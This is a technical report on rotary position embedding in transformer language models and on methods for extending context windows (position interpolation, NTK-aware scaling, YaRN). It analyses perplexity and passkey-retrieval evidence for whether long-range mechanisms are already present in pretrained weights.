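# RoPE rescaling and context-window extension as evidence of intact mechanisms

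## Rotary position encoding and two explanations of failure at long lengths

Context-window extension means making a language model work on texts longer than any it was trained on. Developers train most language models on sequences up to a fixed maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words), called the trained length, L. For LLaMA, which Meta released in 2023, L was 2,048 tokens. Many models get sharply worse past L. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* that at twice the trained length, LLaMA's predictions are about as bad as an untrained network's. Yet the same models recover much of their ability when engineers rescale the signal that encodes each token's position, in some cases without changing any of the model's weights (its learned numbers).

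Besides its practical uses, the recovery is evidence about what the model had already learned. Changing the position signal adds no knowledge of language, so a model that can handle 8,000 tokens after the change may have had that ability in its weights all along. Whether the recovery supports this conclusion depends on exactly what changed and which abilities returned.

### How rotary position embedding works

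Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, a component called attention moves information between tokens. It multiplies each token's vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The attention score for a token and an earlier token is the dot product of the first token's query and the earlier token's key, divided by the square root of d, the number of coordinates in each. Softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The token then receives the weighted average of the earlier tokens' values. An attention unit with its own set of matrices is called a head. Each layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA has 32 heads, each with d = 128.

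The dot product alone carries no trace of order. The same query and key give the same score whether their tokens stand side by side or a thousand places apart. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, supplied the missing information with rotary position embedding, or RoPE. It splits the d coordinates of every query and key into d/2 pairs, treats each pair as an arrow in a plane, and turns the arrow by an angle proportional to the token's position. At position m, pair j turns by

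m·θ_j, where θ_j = b^(−2j/d) and j = 0, 1, …, d/2 − 1.

The base b is 10,000 in the original design. The pair's frequency θ_j, in radians per token, decreases as j increases.

Although each rotation uses an absolute position, the score depends only on the distance between the two tokens. To see this, write the two coordinates of pair j as complex numbers, Q for the query and K for the key. Turning an arrow by an angle φ means multiplying by e^(iφ), and the dot product of two arrows is the real part of one times the conjugate of the other. For a query at position m and a key at position n, pair j therefore contributes

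Re[ Q·e^(imθ_j) · K̄·e^(−inθ_j) ] = Re[ Q·K̄·e^(i(m−n)θ_j) ].

The score depends on the tokens' positions only through their difference, m − n. EleutherAI's *Rotary Embeddings* explains this geometrically. If both tokens shift by the same number of places, both arrows turn by the same extra angle, so the angle between them doesn't change. Dimension pair j contributes A·cos((m−n)θ_j) + B·sin((m−n)θ_j) to the score, where A and B come from the content of the two tokens. The full score is the sum of 64 such waves when d = 128.

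The formula is defined at every position, however large, including fractional ones. Su and colleagues listed "flexibility of sequence length" among its advantages. Wu, Du and Peng note in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) that RoPE and its variants remain in wide use. The formula itself has no limit at 2,048, so the abrupt failure past L needs an explanation.

### Which rotations a model meets in training

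The wavelength of a pair, λ_j = 2π/θ_j, is the number of tokens it needs for one full turn. Here are some of the 64 pairs in a head with b = 10,000, d = 128 and L = 2,048:

| Pair j | Frequency θ_j (radians per token) | Wavelength (tokens) | Turns in 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 6.3 | 326 |
| 32 | 0.01 | 628 | 3.3 |
| 40 | 0.0032 | 1,987 | 1.03 |
| 41 | 0.0027 | 2,295 | 0.89 |
| 63 | 0.000115 | about 54,000 | 0.04 |

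The fastest pair completes hundreds of turns by the end of a training text, while the slowest rotates only about 14 degrees. The 23 slowest pairs, from pair 41 on, never complete a turn in training. *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation* (2023) introduced the name "critical dimension" for the boundary between these pairs and the rest. The boundary remains even with a larger base and a longer training text. In Llama-3-8B, trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, 29 of the 64 pairs never complete a turn, according to *CoPE* (2026).

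When a text is longer than those used in training, the fast pairs meet no new angles, because they have already passed through every angle many times. The slow pairs, however, reach angles outside the training range, as *Resonance RoPE* (2024) explains. In an 8,192-token text, pair 63 of the LLaMA-style head turns through as much as 54 degrees, but training covered only the first 14.

This matters because models appear to rely on their slow pairs. *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie, 2026) measured how much each frequency contributes to attention scores in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The contributions were nearly equal with random initial weights, but after training most of the total came from a limited range of low frequencies.

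The critical dimension is still only a rough guide, since a pair that completes 0.89 of a turn is in nearly the same situation as one that completes 1.03. *Position Encoding in Transformers* (2026), a survey, warns against reading formulas based on the critical dimension as a hard limit on context length across models.

### Missing computation or unfamiliar input

Suppose a model answers questions about a 2,000-token text but fails on an 8,000-token one. One explanation is that the model lacks the necessary computation, because training never rewarded linking tokens 5,000 positions apart and so no attention head learned to do it. The other is that the model has the computation, but it fails because its inputs are outside the range it was trained on. This report calls a computation in the second case an "intact mechanism."

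Chen and colleagues describe models failing beyond L even when the evidence they need is nearby. With L = 2,048, for example, a model asked a question at position 3,000 cannot use evidence at position 2,900. The model certainly has the computation for a distance of 100 tokens, which is familiar from training, so the likely cause is the rest of the text. The query also forms scores with tokens more than 2,048 places back, at unfamiliar angles. Because softmax divides a fixed total among all the tokens, a few abnormally high scores can take weight away from the right one. Unfamiliar angles therefore do damage whether or not the model lacks a computation for long distances. This does not yet show that the model has such a computation.

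*LeRoPE* (2026), a study of models that learn their own frequencies, slowed the rotations only in the band of frequencies that dominates the positional signal. This alone prevented the sharp rise in prediction error past the trained length and roughly matched a more elaborate method that adjusts the whole range, which helps narrow down where the failure starts.

*Jet-Long* (2026) lists a cause of failure separate from unfamiliar angles, which is that softmax spreads its weight more thinly as the number of keys grows. If the wanted token scores 10 points above every other token, it receives 91% of the weight among 2,048 tokens but 40% among 32,768. Another possible cause is disturbance of the attention sink, a token (usually the first) that absorbs attention when no token is relevant to a head. Both causes are consistent with the "present but unfamiliar" explanation, but correcting the angles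 would not necessarily fix either.

To separate missing from unfamiliar, one wants to change the inputs and hold the computation fixed. Remapping does this. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, give a general form for it. If f(x, m, θ) is the rotated query or key for a token x at position m, a remapping replaces it with

f(x, g(m), h(θ)),

where g changes the positions and h changes the frequencies. The learned matrices inside f stay as they were. The simplest case is position interpolation, which leaves the frequencies alone and sets g(m) = m/s. Here s is the scale factor, the new length divided by L. With s = 4, position 8,192 becomes position 2,048, and pair 63 goes back to its arc of 14 degrees. If the model then works at 8,192 tokens with its old weights, the missing-computation explanation is wrong for whatever task it now performs.

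### What perplexity, passkeys and needles measure

"Works" needs a measure, and the usual ones differ a good deal in what they can establish. The commonest is perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

exp( −(1/n) · Σ log P(x_i | x_1, …, x_(i−1)) ),

where P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among seven tokens. Lower is better.

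A perplexity above 1,000 is good evidence that something has broken, but a return to 7 is much weaker evidence that long-range computation works, because most tokens do not need it. *Short-Context Dominance* (Vakilian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of the preceding text models needed for next-token predictions they got right with confidence. For 75 to 80% of these predictions, the last 96 tokens were enough, even in documents of several thousand tokens. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-Context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that in a collection of government reports, distant context raised the probability of the correct token more than sevenfold for fewer than 10% of tokens. Ordinary perplexity averages over all tokens, which dilutes the contribution of those that depend on distant context. Across nine models, it had almost no correlation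 with scores on a long-context benchmark (−0.18), while perplexity on the context-dependent tokens alone had a correlation of −0.96.

*Can Perplexity Reflect Large Language Model's Ability in Long Text Understanding?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows most directly that a model can achieve good perplexity on long texts without seeing beyond 4,000 tokens. Llama 2 predicted each token of a set of books from only the 4,000 tokens before it. Its perplexity was about 6.9, lower (better) than the 7.4 and 7.9 of two long-context models given 76,000-token inputs. The comparison somewhat favors Llama 2 because the two calculations differ, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. Among the long-context models, the one with the best perplexity found the right line in a long list 6.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for the best model at this task.

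*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves that the problem with perplexity is not only a poor choice of test texts. The proof covers transformers that copy strings of zeros and ones, with position encodings of a class that includes RoPE. If such a model copies arbitrarily long stretches of some string with full confidence, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly with almost no increase in perplexity. The paper tests this with a row of zeros and the same row ending in a one, where one wrong digit hardly changes an average over thousands of correct ones.

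Retrieval tests avoid the averaging. In the passkey test, the experimenter hides a random number of five or six digits in a long run of filler sentences ("The grass is green. The sky is blue.") and asks the model for it at the end. The needle-in-a-haystack test, in the version on PyPI's *Needle In A Haystack* page, places a random fact in the middle of a long context, asks the model to retrieve it, and repeats this over many depths and lengths. The filler in the passkey test gives no clue to the number, so a correct answer shows that information has travelled from the passkey's position to the end of the text. A model can have low perplexity and still fail these tests. *LongHeads* (2024) compared several extension methods at up to 32,000 tokens, and one that attends mainly to a local window kept its perplexity low but found only about 10% of the passkeys.

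A retrieval test cannot show that the model understands the long text. The passkey stands out sharply from its surroundings, and almost any model can find it within its normal context, as *LLM Maybe LongLM* (2024) points out. *TransformerFAM* (2024) calls the task a "smoke test" that checks whether one small, important item gets through. *NeedleChain* (2025) makes a similar complaint about needle tests, in which most of the context is irrelevant to the question. The easiness is partly useful here, because if the model can do the task at short lengths, a failure at long ones has to do with length.

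### Three claims that "intact" can make

Calling a mechanism intact after remapping can mean that the old weights can already perform the task at the new length, that the same heads perform it at long and short lengths, or that accuracy is the same at both. None of these guarantees the others. A model might retrieve a passkey at 16,000 tokens through different heads from those it uses at 2,000, or through the same heads but with twice as many errors. Perplexity and retrieval scores don't show which heads a model uses, so identifying them requires examining its internals.

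*SATFormer* (2026) shows why claims about a model's weights should be kept separate from claims about its accuracy. The paper trained a plain transformer on sequences of about 4,000 tokens and, for longer tests, applied YaRN, a remapping that slows some frequencies more than others. Needle accuracy was 68% at 4,000 tokens, 61% at 8,000, 37% at 16,000 and 7% at 32,000. The trained weights are clearly enough for most of the original performance at 8,000 tokens, so "intact" is a fair description there, but it is a poor one at 32,000, where accuracy is nearly gone. The short-length score is needed to interpret these results, because another design in the same comparison found only 13% of needles at 4,000 tokens, and its 5% at 32,000 is therefore hardly evidence about the effect of length.

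The evidence that the old weights suffice is strongest when they are frozen, because the procedure for finding a passkey must then already be in them. The remapping adds only a scale factor and perhaps a few cut-off points, far too little to encode such a procedure. Researchers sometimes choose those numbers by testing on long texts, so the remapping can carry some information from long-text data, but very little.

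Success after further training is harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues trained their remapped models for up to 1,000 steps and found that the choice of training text made little difference. They suggest that the model may only be adapting to the new window "as opposed to acquiring new knowledge". This is plausible, but their training could change every weight in the model, so we can't tell from this result alone whether it adjusted an existing head or built a new one. The most useful experiments therefore test the remapped model both before and after training, so that the difference in scores measures what training added.

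Even with frozen weights, a failed remapping does not show that a computation is missing, although a single success is enough to show that it exists. The remapping may itself have done harm. Position interpolation with s = 4 divides every distance by 4, including the short ones, so neighboring tokens differ by 14 degrees in the fastest pair instead of 57. A head that learned to fetch the token 16 places back will now tend to fetch one about 64 places back. Wu, Liu and Jadbabaie show that position interpolation should help when the relevant distances grow with the length of the text, as they roughly do in natural language, and can fail when those distances stay fixed. When it fails for this reason, the head may be intact but receive the wrong distance as input.

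Different changes to the same frozen weights can also give very different scores. Wu, Du and Peng adjusted the strength or the rotation of the fast pairs, with no training, and raised accuracy on some long-context tasks by as much as 20 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and 25 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. These are the best cases among many, but anyone who tested only the unadjusted models would have underestimated what their weights could do. A persuasive case that a mechanism is absent needs several remappings to fail, including some that leave short distances exactly as they were in training.

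## Position interpolation: LLaMA from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens

In June 2023, Chen and colleagues at Meta used position interpolation to extend LLaMA's context window from 2,048 tokens to as many as 32,768. They divided the positions by the scale factor s, then trained the models briefly on longer texts. A developer known as kaiokendev had the same idea at about the same time in a project called SuperHOT, and described in a blog post how to extend the window from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens. EleutherAI credits both Chen's team and kaiokendev.

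### Why direct extrapolation fails

With its positions left unchanged, LLaMA fails abruptly beyond 2,048 tokens. Chen and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on a collection of books was 7.2 at 2,048 tokens and above 1,000 at every longer length they tried, starting with 4,096. In *LM-Infinite*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) found a similar failure on academic papers, where perplexity rose from 3.8 at 2,000 tokens to 10,000 at 4,000 and 60,000 at 8,000. Guessing uniformly from LLaMA's 32,000-token vocabulary would give a perplexity of 32,000, so at 8,000 tokens the model does worse than random guessing.

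Su and colleagues had derived an upper limit on RoPE's attention scores that shrinks with distance, which suggests that faraway tokens should do little harm. Chen and colleagues reply that this limit is too loose to protect the model. They write the score, before the division by √d, as a function of the distance t between query and key:

a(t) = Re[ Σ h_j·e^(i·t·θ_j) ].

This is the sum of 64 waves described earlier, where h_j is the product Q·K̄ for pair j. With this many wavelengths, some choices of h_j keep the sum small from t = 0 to t = L but let it grow very large afterwards. Training never includes distances beyond L, so it doesn't rule these choices out.

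To illustrate this, Chen and colleagues drew a random number for each of 2,048 distances and fitted the waves to these numbers by least squares. The fitted curve stayed roughly between −1 and 1 up to t = 2,048 and then exceeded 8,000. This shows only that an explosion is possible, because nothing in the fit comes from LLaMA. No wave can exceed its own size |h_j|, so a sum of 8,000 requires an average |h_j| of at least 125, with the waves cancelling almost perfectly inside the trained range. Least squares can produce such values, but a trained model might never do so. Chen and colleagues note that a penalty on large coefficients can keep the curve about as small outside the range as inside it.

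Han and colleagues recorded the largest attention scores in each head of Llama 2, whose trained length is 4,096 tokens, on papers cut to about 8,000 tokens. The average across heads rose sharply once the text passed the trained length. This is good evidence that scores become abnormal, though it doesn't identify which frequencies are responsible.

### The interpolation bound and the factor of 600

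Position interpolation has the same effect as dividing every rotation frequency by s. It keeps all distances within the trained length, but it gives most tokens fractional positions, which never occurred in training. Chen and colleagues prove that scores at fractional distances stay close to those at the neighboring whole-number distances. Take a distance t between two consecutive whole numbers and draw a straight line between the scores at those two points. A smooth curve departs from such a line by at most M/8, where M is the largest size of the curve's second derivative, which measures how sharply it bends. Differentiating a wave twice multiplies its size by θ_j², so

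M ≤ max|h_j| · Σ θ_j² = max|h_j| · Σ b^(−4j/d).

For b = 10,000 and d = 128, each term of the last sum is 0.75 times the one before, and the total is 4.0. The score therefore differs from the line by at most 0.5·max|h_j|. The 16 fastest pairs make up 99% of the sum, because the slower waves are nearly straight between consecutive whole numbers.

The paper's own constant is 0.43. In its last step, the paper replaces the sum with d/(4 ln b), which is about 3.5 and slightly too small to be an upper bound, though correcting this changes little.

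For direct extrapolation, Chen and colleagues use Su and colleagues' bound, which for LLaMA is at least about 256·max|h_j|. Their claim that the interpolation bound is about 600 times smaller comes from dividing 256 by 0.43. With the corrected constant, the ratio is 512.

Neither number measures how much less extreme the real scores are with interpolation, because actual scores may lie far below their upper bounds. The extrapolation bound is certainly too high, since 64 waves of size at most max|h_j| can't add up to more than 64·max|h_j|, a quarter of the bound used in the comparison. The extrapolation bound also applies to the whole score, while the interpolation bound applies only to the gap between a score and its neighbors. That gap is equally small at fractional distances beyond L, where the neighbors may be abnormal too.

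The argument for interpolation therefore depends on training having made scores reasonable at whole-number distances below L, which the theorem doesn't prove. This assumption is plausible, and if it holds, scores won't explode at fractional distances below L either.

### Perplexity and retrieval before and after training

Chen and colleagues applied the method to LLaMA models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters. They then trained each model, usually for 1,000 steps, to predict the next token in long passages from the Pile, a large text collection. For comparison, they trained other copies on long passages for up to 10,000 steps without scaling the positions.

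They also measured the 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on books before any fine-tuning. Each fine-tuning step used 64 passages of 8,192 tokens or 128 passages of 16,384, which gives the token counts below.

| Training steps | Perplexity at 8,192 | Tokens of training | Perplexity at 16,384 | Tokens of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.10 | 0 | 112.13 | 0 |
| 200 | 7.12 | 105 million | 7.05 | 419 million |
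| 1,000 | 6.95 | 524 million | 6.83 | 2.1 billion |

The top row shows the results with frozen weights. Perplexity is an exponential, so these numbers are best compared by their logarithms. On that scale, rescaling alone removed at least 83% of the excess error at 8,192 tokens and at least 44% at 16,384, relative to the model after 1,000 steps of fine-tuning. Unfamiliar positions therefore caused most of the collapse past L, at least for s = 4.

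A perplexity of 16 is still poor. Giving the original model only the last 2,048 tokens would give a perplexity of about 7. The frozen model no longer collapses at 8,192 tokens, but its perplexity gives no sign that it benefits from the extra text.

After training, the 7-billion-parameter model extended to 32,768 tokens had a perplexity of 7.23 on books with 2,048 tokens of context and 6.77 with 32,768. The improvement is small, as one would expect when most tokens depend on nearby text. On mathematical papers, the same model's perplexity fell until the context reached 16,384 tokens, where it was 2.24, then rose to 2.48 at 32,768. The 13-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal.

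For the passkey test, Chen and colleagues placed a five-digit number at 32 evenly spaced distances from the end of the text and ran ten trials at each. They defined a model's effective window as the greatest distance up to which it retrieved the number in at least 20% of trials at every distance tested. After 200 steps of fine-tuning, the rescaled 7-billion-parameter models had effective windows of 8,192, 16,384 and 32,768 tokens, the full target in each case. The unscaled copy with a target of 8,192 reached only 2,560 tokens after 10,000 steps.

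A threshold of 20% is low, because a model could fail eight times in ten at every distance and still be credited with the full window. Two correct answers out of ten still show that information reached the end of the text, since a random guess succeeds once in 100,000 tries. The result was also a little unstable. The effective window of the 32,768-token model fell to 18,432 at 600 steps and was back at 32,768 by 800.

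Harder tests give more mixed results. In *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models from a Distributional Perspective*, Wu, Gu and colleagues (2024) extended Llama 2 from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens with 500 steps of training and tested it on RULER, a benchmark for retrieval from long texts. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 82 at 4,000 tokens and zero at 8,000 and 16,000. With position interpolation, it scored 75, 73 and 69. The extended model therefore kept most of the original's performance at four times the trained length. Of the 13 points it lost at 16,000 tokens, 7 were already missing at 4,000, so the length of the text can't explain the whole loss.

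Other researchers found weaker results on needle tests. Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the RoPE Extensions of Long-Context LLMs*, found that Llama 2 passed more needle tests with position interpolation than with direct extrapolation, but failures became more common with length until nearly all tests failed. The 13-billion-parameter model gained more than the 7-billion one, and a 3-billion-parameter model passed only a few tests at longer lengths. Errors tended to occur where attention was most spread out over the text. *How to Train Long-Context Language Models (Effectively)* (2024) includes position interpolation among the minimal-training methods that fail even the simple needle test. These results are compatible with the passkey scores, since the passkey threshold was low and a number is easy to spot in repetitive filler, but they are evidence against Chen and colleagues'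 description of the longer windows as "fully effective".

Chen and colleagues also trained a model with a 16,384-token context window to summarize government reports. On three measures of word overlap with human summaries, it scored higher than the smaller of two specialized models on one and lower on the other two. The model trained on the summarization data for 10 epochs, so its score is weak evidence about what it had learned in pretraining.

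### The cost at short lengths

The crowding of neighboring tokens is worst at s = 16, where the fastest coordinate pair turns by only 3.6 degrees from one token to the next. Chen and colleagues tested the extended 7-billion-parameter models on ordinary benchmarks whose texts fit within 2,048 tokens:

| Context window | BoolQ | RACE-M | PIQA | WinoGrande |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (original) | 76.1 | 55.7 | 78.9 | 69.6 |
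| 8,192 | 73.2 | 53.8 | 78.2 | 69.0 |
| 16,384 | 69.8 | 53.3 | 77.6 | 67.8 |
| 32,768 | 64.7 | 50.1 | 77.2 | 66.9 |

The score falls most on BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a short paragraph. Random guessing would score 50, so the 32,768-token model has lost nearly half of its lead over chance. Chen and colleagues suggest that BoolQ requires close attention to word order, which crowded positions would be expected to damage. The score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with very short texts, hardly changes. Perplexity on books at 2,048 tokens barely reflects the loss, rising only from 7.20 to 7.23.

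Some of this drop may come from the training text rather than from position interpolation. When Chen and colleagues trained the 8,192-token model on RedPajama, another text collection, it scored 75.5 on BoolQ, recovering most of the three points lost with the Pile. They did not repeat this at 32,768 tokens, where the drop is much larger.

Measurements of attention support the idea that the crowding itself does harm. Zhong and colleagues compared how Llama 2 spreads its attention with and without each remapping. At 8,000 tokens, position interpolation roughly restored the pattern the model shows at 2,000. On texts of 2,000 tokens, however, it disturbed attention more than YaRN and the similar NTK-aware scaling did. The published values exceed the mathematical maximum of the measure, Jensen–Shannon divergence, so only their ranking is usable.

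### Whether the ability was "innate"

Chen and colleagues conclude that their results highlight the "innate ability" of transformers to handle sequences longer than those in training. Their best evidence is the comparison with a model trained without rescaling. At a target of 8,192 tokens, the rescaled model retrieved passkeys across the whole window after 105 million tokens of training, while the unscaled copy could barely retrieve them beyond 2,048 tokens after 5.2 billion, fifty times as many. If a few hundred steps on long passages were enough to build long-range retrieval from scratch, the unscaled copy should have built it too. More likely, rescaling put the model close to a working solution it had already learned in pretraining.

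Meta pretrained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on about a trillion tokens, so 105 million tokens is about 0.01% of that. Even the full 1,000 steps at 32,768 tokens, which come to 4.2 billion, are only 0.4%. Chen and colleagues also mention reports from hobbyists that the method works with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additions. The small amount of training and the LoRA reports both suggest that the adjustment doesn't need a large change to the network.

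The comparison has problems, though. The unscaled copy began with a perplexity above 1,000, so its training first had to repair a broken model, and a bad starting point can slow any kind of learning. Training did lower its perplexity at 8,192 tokens to 7.69, but that was worse than its 7.21 at 2,048 tokens, and it still couldn't find distant passkeys. It may have learned to disregard distant tokens, which would stop the damage without providing long-range retrieval. Chen and colleagues didn't examine its attention, so this is a guess.

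The other problem is that the passkey results start at step 200, so we don't know whether the rescaled model could retrieve anything from beyond 2,048 tokens before training. The perplexities at step 0 show that the frozen weights could still model language in a longer text, but that is a weaker ability than retrieval. Training also had more to correct at larger scale factors, since perplexity before training was seven times higher at s = 8 than at s = 4. There is no figure for s = 16.

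I therefore read "innate" as a claim about how little adjustment the model needed. The evidence for that claim is good at s = 4 and less direct at s = 16. The stronger claim, that the pretrained weights could already retrieve across the longer window, needs a retrieval test with frozen weights.

### Angles that fall between the trained ones

The case for intact mechanisms depends on remapping giving the model familiar inputs. Position interpolation keeps every position inside the trained range, but Wu and colleagues object that many of the resulting angles never occurred in pretraining. They divided the circle into 360 one-degree intervals and counted how often the rotation angle of each coordinate pair in Llama 2 fell in each interval over 4,096 positions. For some pairs, many intervals were empty, and interpolation to 8,192 tokens moved tokens into them.

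Pair 22, one of their examples, has a wavelength of almost exactly 149 tokens, so it returns to nearly the same 149 angles on every turn, about 2.4 degrees apart. No amount of training on 4,096-token texts would fill the gaps between these angles. With s = 2, every odd-numbered position falls midway between two of them.

The middle of a gap is only 1.2 degrees from an angle seen in training, and a shift of that size changes the pair's contribution to the score by at most about 2% of |h_j|. The fractional positions also create new combinations of angles across pairs, but the score is the sum of the pairs' contributions, so the interpolation bound covers these combinations too. For a single attention score, interpolation therefore stays close to what the model saw in training, whereas direct extrapolation can carry a slow pair far outside the arc it covered.

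Experiments suggest that small gaps do some harm. *Resonance RoPE* rounds each wavelength to a whole number of tokens, so that the faster pairs repeat exactly the same angles at positions beyond L. In two-layer transformers trained on 64-token sequences and tested on 256, adding this rounding to YaRN raised accuracy on the hardest of three tasks from 34% to 48%. In Llama 2 chat models, the average gain on a set of long-text tasks was at most one percentage point. The paper didn't test rounding together with position interpolation, so it supports the objection only indirectly.

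The cleanest test would use fractional positions in a short text, without any training, to rule out effects of text length. Wang, Ding and colleagues ran a similar test in *Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling* (2025), which studied why models overlook information in the middle of their context. They applied mild position interpolation to Vicuna-7B, a chat model, on questions about several documents. Average accuracy rose from 61.9% to 63.3%. Accuracy rose by four points when the relevant document was in the middle and fell by less than half a point when it was at the end. If unfamiliar angles were harmful in themselves, average accuracy should have dropped. This result does not extend to large scale factors, which pack positions much closer together.

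Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue, by contrast, in *A Training-Free Length Extrapolation Approach for LLMs* that fractional positions can produce abnormal scores. Their method avoids fractional angles. For a distance of 7.3, it interpolates between the scores at 7 and 8, then adds random noise to imitate RoPE's oscillation. On long-text tasks with Llama 3, it performed better on average than several other training-free methods. But it also assigns positions differently and leaves nearby distances unchanged, so the gain can't be credited to avoiding fractional angles. The interpolation bound makes their explanation doubtful, since a score at 7.3 can be extreme only if its neighbors are extreme or some |h_j| is very large.

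The greater danger is probably that a familiar angle corresponds to the wrong distance after interpolation. Arithmetic depends heavily on exact distances, and position interpolation can fail badly on it.

Position interpolation avoids this problem in image models. *Parabolic Positional Encoding* (2026) tested vision models at higher resolutions than those used in training and found that interpolating positions at test time greatly improved one common encoding. When an image doubles in resolution, every object in it covers twice as many patches in each direction, so halving the positions restores the distances that the model learned. The words in a sentence are no further apart in a longer document, so halving their positions makes them closer together than the model learned.

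## NTK-aware scaling and YaRN: rescaling each frequency by a different amount

Position interpolation slows all the RoPE pairs by the same factor, s, by dividing every position by s. In mid-2023, soon after Chen and colleagues released their paper, a developer known as bloc97 argued on Reddit that this brings neighboring tokens so close together that the model can't distinguish their order. In the post, *NTK-Aware Scaled RoPE allows LLaMA models to have extended (8k+) context size*, bloc97 proposed slowing the slowest pair by s, the fastest not at all, and the rest by amounts in between. With this change, LLaMA 7B handled 4,096 tokens, twice its trained length, with little increase in perplexity and no further training.

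The name "NTK-aware" comes from neural tangent kernel theory, a mathematical account of how neural networks learn. According to the theory, a network has trouble learning rapid variation along an input such as position unless the features describing that input also vary rapidly. RoPE's fast pairs are such features, and position interpolation slows them. But the theory is about learning, and bloc97 tested LLaMA without further training. A simpler explanation is that pretraining fitted each head's weights to particular angles. Position interpolation shrinks those angles, so the head gets the wrong input, even if a network could learn to use the smaller ones.

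The post also wrongly cites Chen and colleagues' factor of 600, which is a ratio between two bounds, as a limit on how far one can scale positions down.

### Deriving the new base

bloc97 changed the frequencies by changing RoPE's base. The fastest pair has frequency b^0 = 1 whatever the base, so a new base leaves it alone automatically. The slowest pair, j = d/2 − 1, has frequency b^(−(d−2)/d). To slow it by exactly s, the new base b' must satisfy

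b'^(−(d−2)/d) = b^(−(d−2)/d) / s,

which gives

b' = b·s^(d/(d−2)).

For s = 4 and d = 128, the exponent is 128/126 and the new base is about 40,900. Changing the base slows pair j by a factor of s^(2j/(d−2)), or s^(j/63) in LLaMA. With s = 4, the factor is 1 for pair 0, about 2 for pair 32 and 4 for pair 63.

Many developers make the same change under the name "adjusted base frequency". Peng and colleagues point out that Code Llama, Meta's programming model, raised the base from 10,000 to 1,000,000, which is NTK-aware scaling with s of about 93. The main difference in practice is that bloc97's formula computes a base for a chosen s, often for use without training, while developers who adjust the base frequency usually pick a large round number and then train on longer texts.

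bloc97 also tried a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA chat model on most of Chen and colleagues' own paper, about 6,200 tokens, with no long-text training. The model's summary was sensible, and it correctly answered that the fine-tuning took 1,000 steps, but it garbled the factor of 600. This is an informal sign that frozen weights can find facts in a text three times the trained length. The post doesn't record how far the right answer lay from the question, so the model may not have needed to look beyond 2,048 tokens.

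### How far a new base reaches

NTK-aware scaling lets some slow pairs rotate past the angles they covered in training. With s = 4, the text is four times as long, but only pair 63 slows by a full factor of 4. Pair 50, for example, covered 88 degrees in training and slows by a factor of 3, so it reaches 117 degrees at position 8,192. Peng and colleagues note that because some pairs go slightly out of bounds, users have to set s higher than the extension they want.

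One can estimate how much higher. Pair j stays within its trained arc up to position L·s^(j/63). Among the pairs that never complete a turn in training, this limit is lowest for pair 41, so LLaMA should meet only familiar angles up to about 2,048·s^0.65 tokens. Peng and colleagues measured the perplexity of the untrained LLaMA 7B on ten long documents from Proof-pile, a collection of mathematical texts, and their results fit this estimate well:

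| s | Estimated reach (tokens) | Perplexity at 4,096 | at 8,192 | at 16,384 | at 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3,200 | 5.97 | – | – | – |
| 4 | 5,000 | 3.84 | above 10 | – | – |
| 8 | 7,900 | 4.27 | 4.24 | above 10 | – |
| 16 | 12,400 | 5.02 | 5.22 | 6.85 | above 10 |

Perplexity does not visibly rise when a text is 3% longer than the estimated reach. It is clearly higher at about 30% over, and above 10 at 60% or more. This is good evidence that the failure begins when slow pairs rotate beyond the arcs they covered in training. The estimate also explains why bloc97's post gives 8 as the setting that matches position interpolation with s = 4. Solving 2,048·s^0.65 = 8,192 for that setting gives s = 8.4.

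The same calculation works for Code Llama, whose parent model, Llama 2, had a trained length of 4,096. With a base of 1,000,000, the slow pairs should stay within the range of angles seen in pretraining up to about 112,000 tokens. In Peng and colleagues' tests, the perplexity of the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama stayed at 2.54 to 2.55 from 65,536 to 98,304 tokens, then rose to 2.71 at 131,072. The 13-billion-parameter model's perplexity also rose between 98,304 and 131,072. Meta had trained both models on texts of only about 16,000 tokens after changing the base. The range of angles from pretraining therefore predicts where these models begin to fail much better than the length of their later training texts.

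A large fixed s has a cost on short texts, because it changes the frequencies even when the text would fit the original window. Another developer, emozilla, proposed dynamic scaling, which recomputes s as the text grows:

s = max(1, n/L),

where n is the current number of tokens. Up to L tokens, the model runs exactly as before. The method does complicate text generation, since a model normally stores each token's rotated key for reuse. When s changes, every earlier key needs a new rotation, so the software has to store the keys unrotated.

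Peng and colleagues write that dynamic NTK-aware scaling works "exceptionally well" without training, but the experiment they cite tests dynamic position interpolation and dynamic YaRN. In their main table, dynamic NTK-aware scaling has a perplexity of 5.97 at 4,096 tokens and above 10 from 8,192 tokens on. This matches the reach estimate, because setting s to n/L always gives slightly too small a base. A larger s at each length would probably lower the perplexity.

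### How YaRN divides the frequencies

bloc97 and emozilla went on to write the YaRN paper with two colleagues. Their method starts from the number of turns that each pair completed in training,

r = L/λ,

where λ is the pair's wavelength. A pair with r above 32 keeps its frequency. One with r below 1, which never completed a turn, slows by the full factor s, just as in position interpolation. Between these thresholds, YaRN mixes the two treatments. It computes a weight

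γ = (r − 1)/(32 − 1),

sets γ to 0 below the lower threshold and to 1 above the upper one, and gives the pair the new frequency

h(θ) = (1 − γ)·θ/s + γ·θ.

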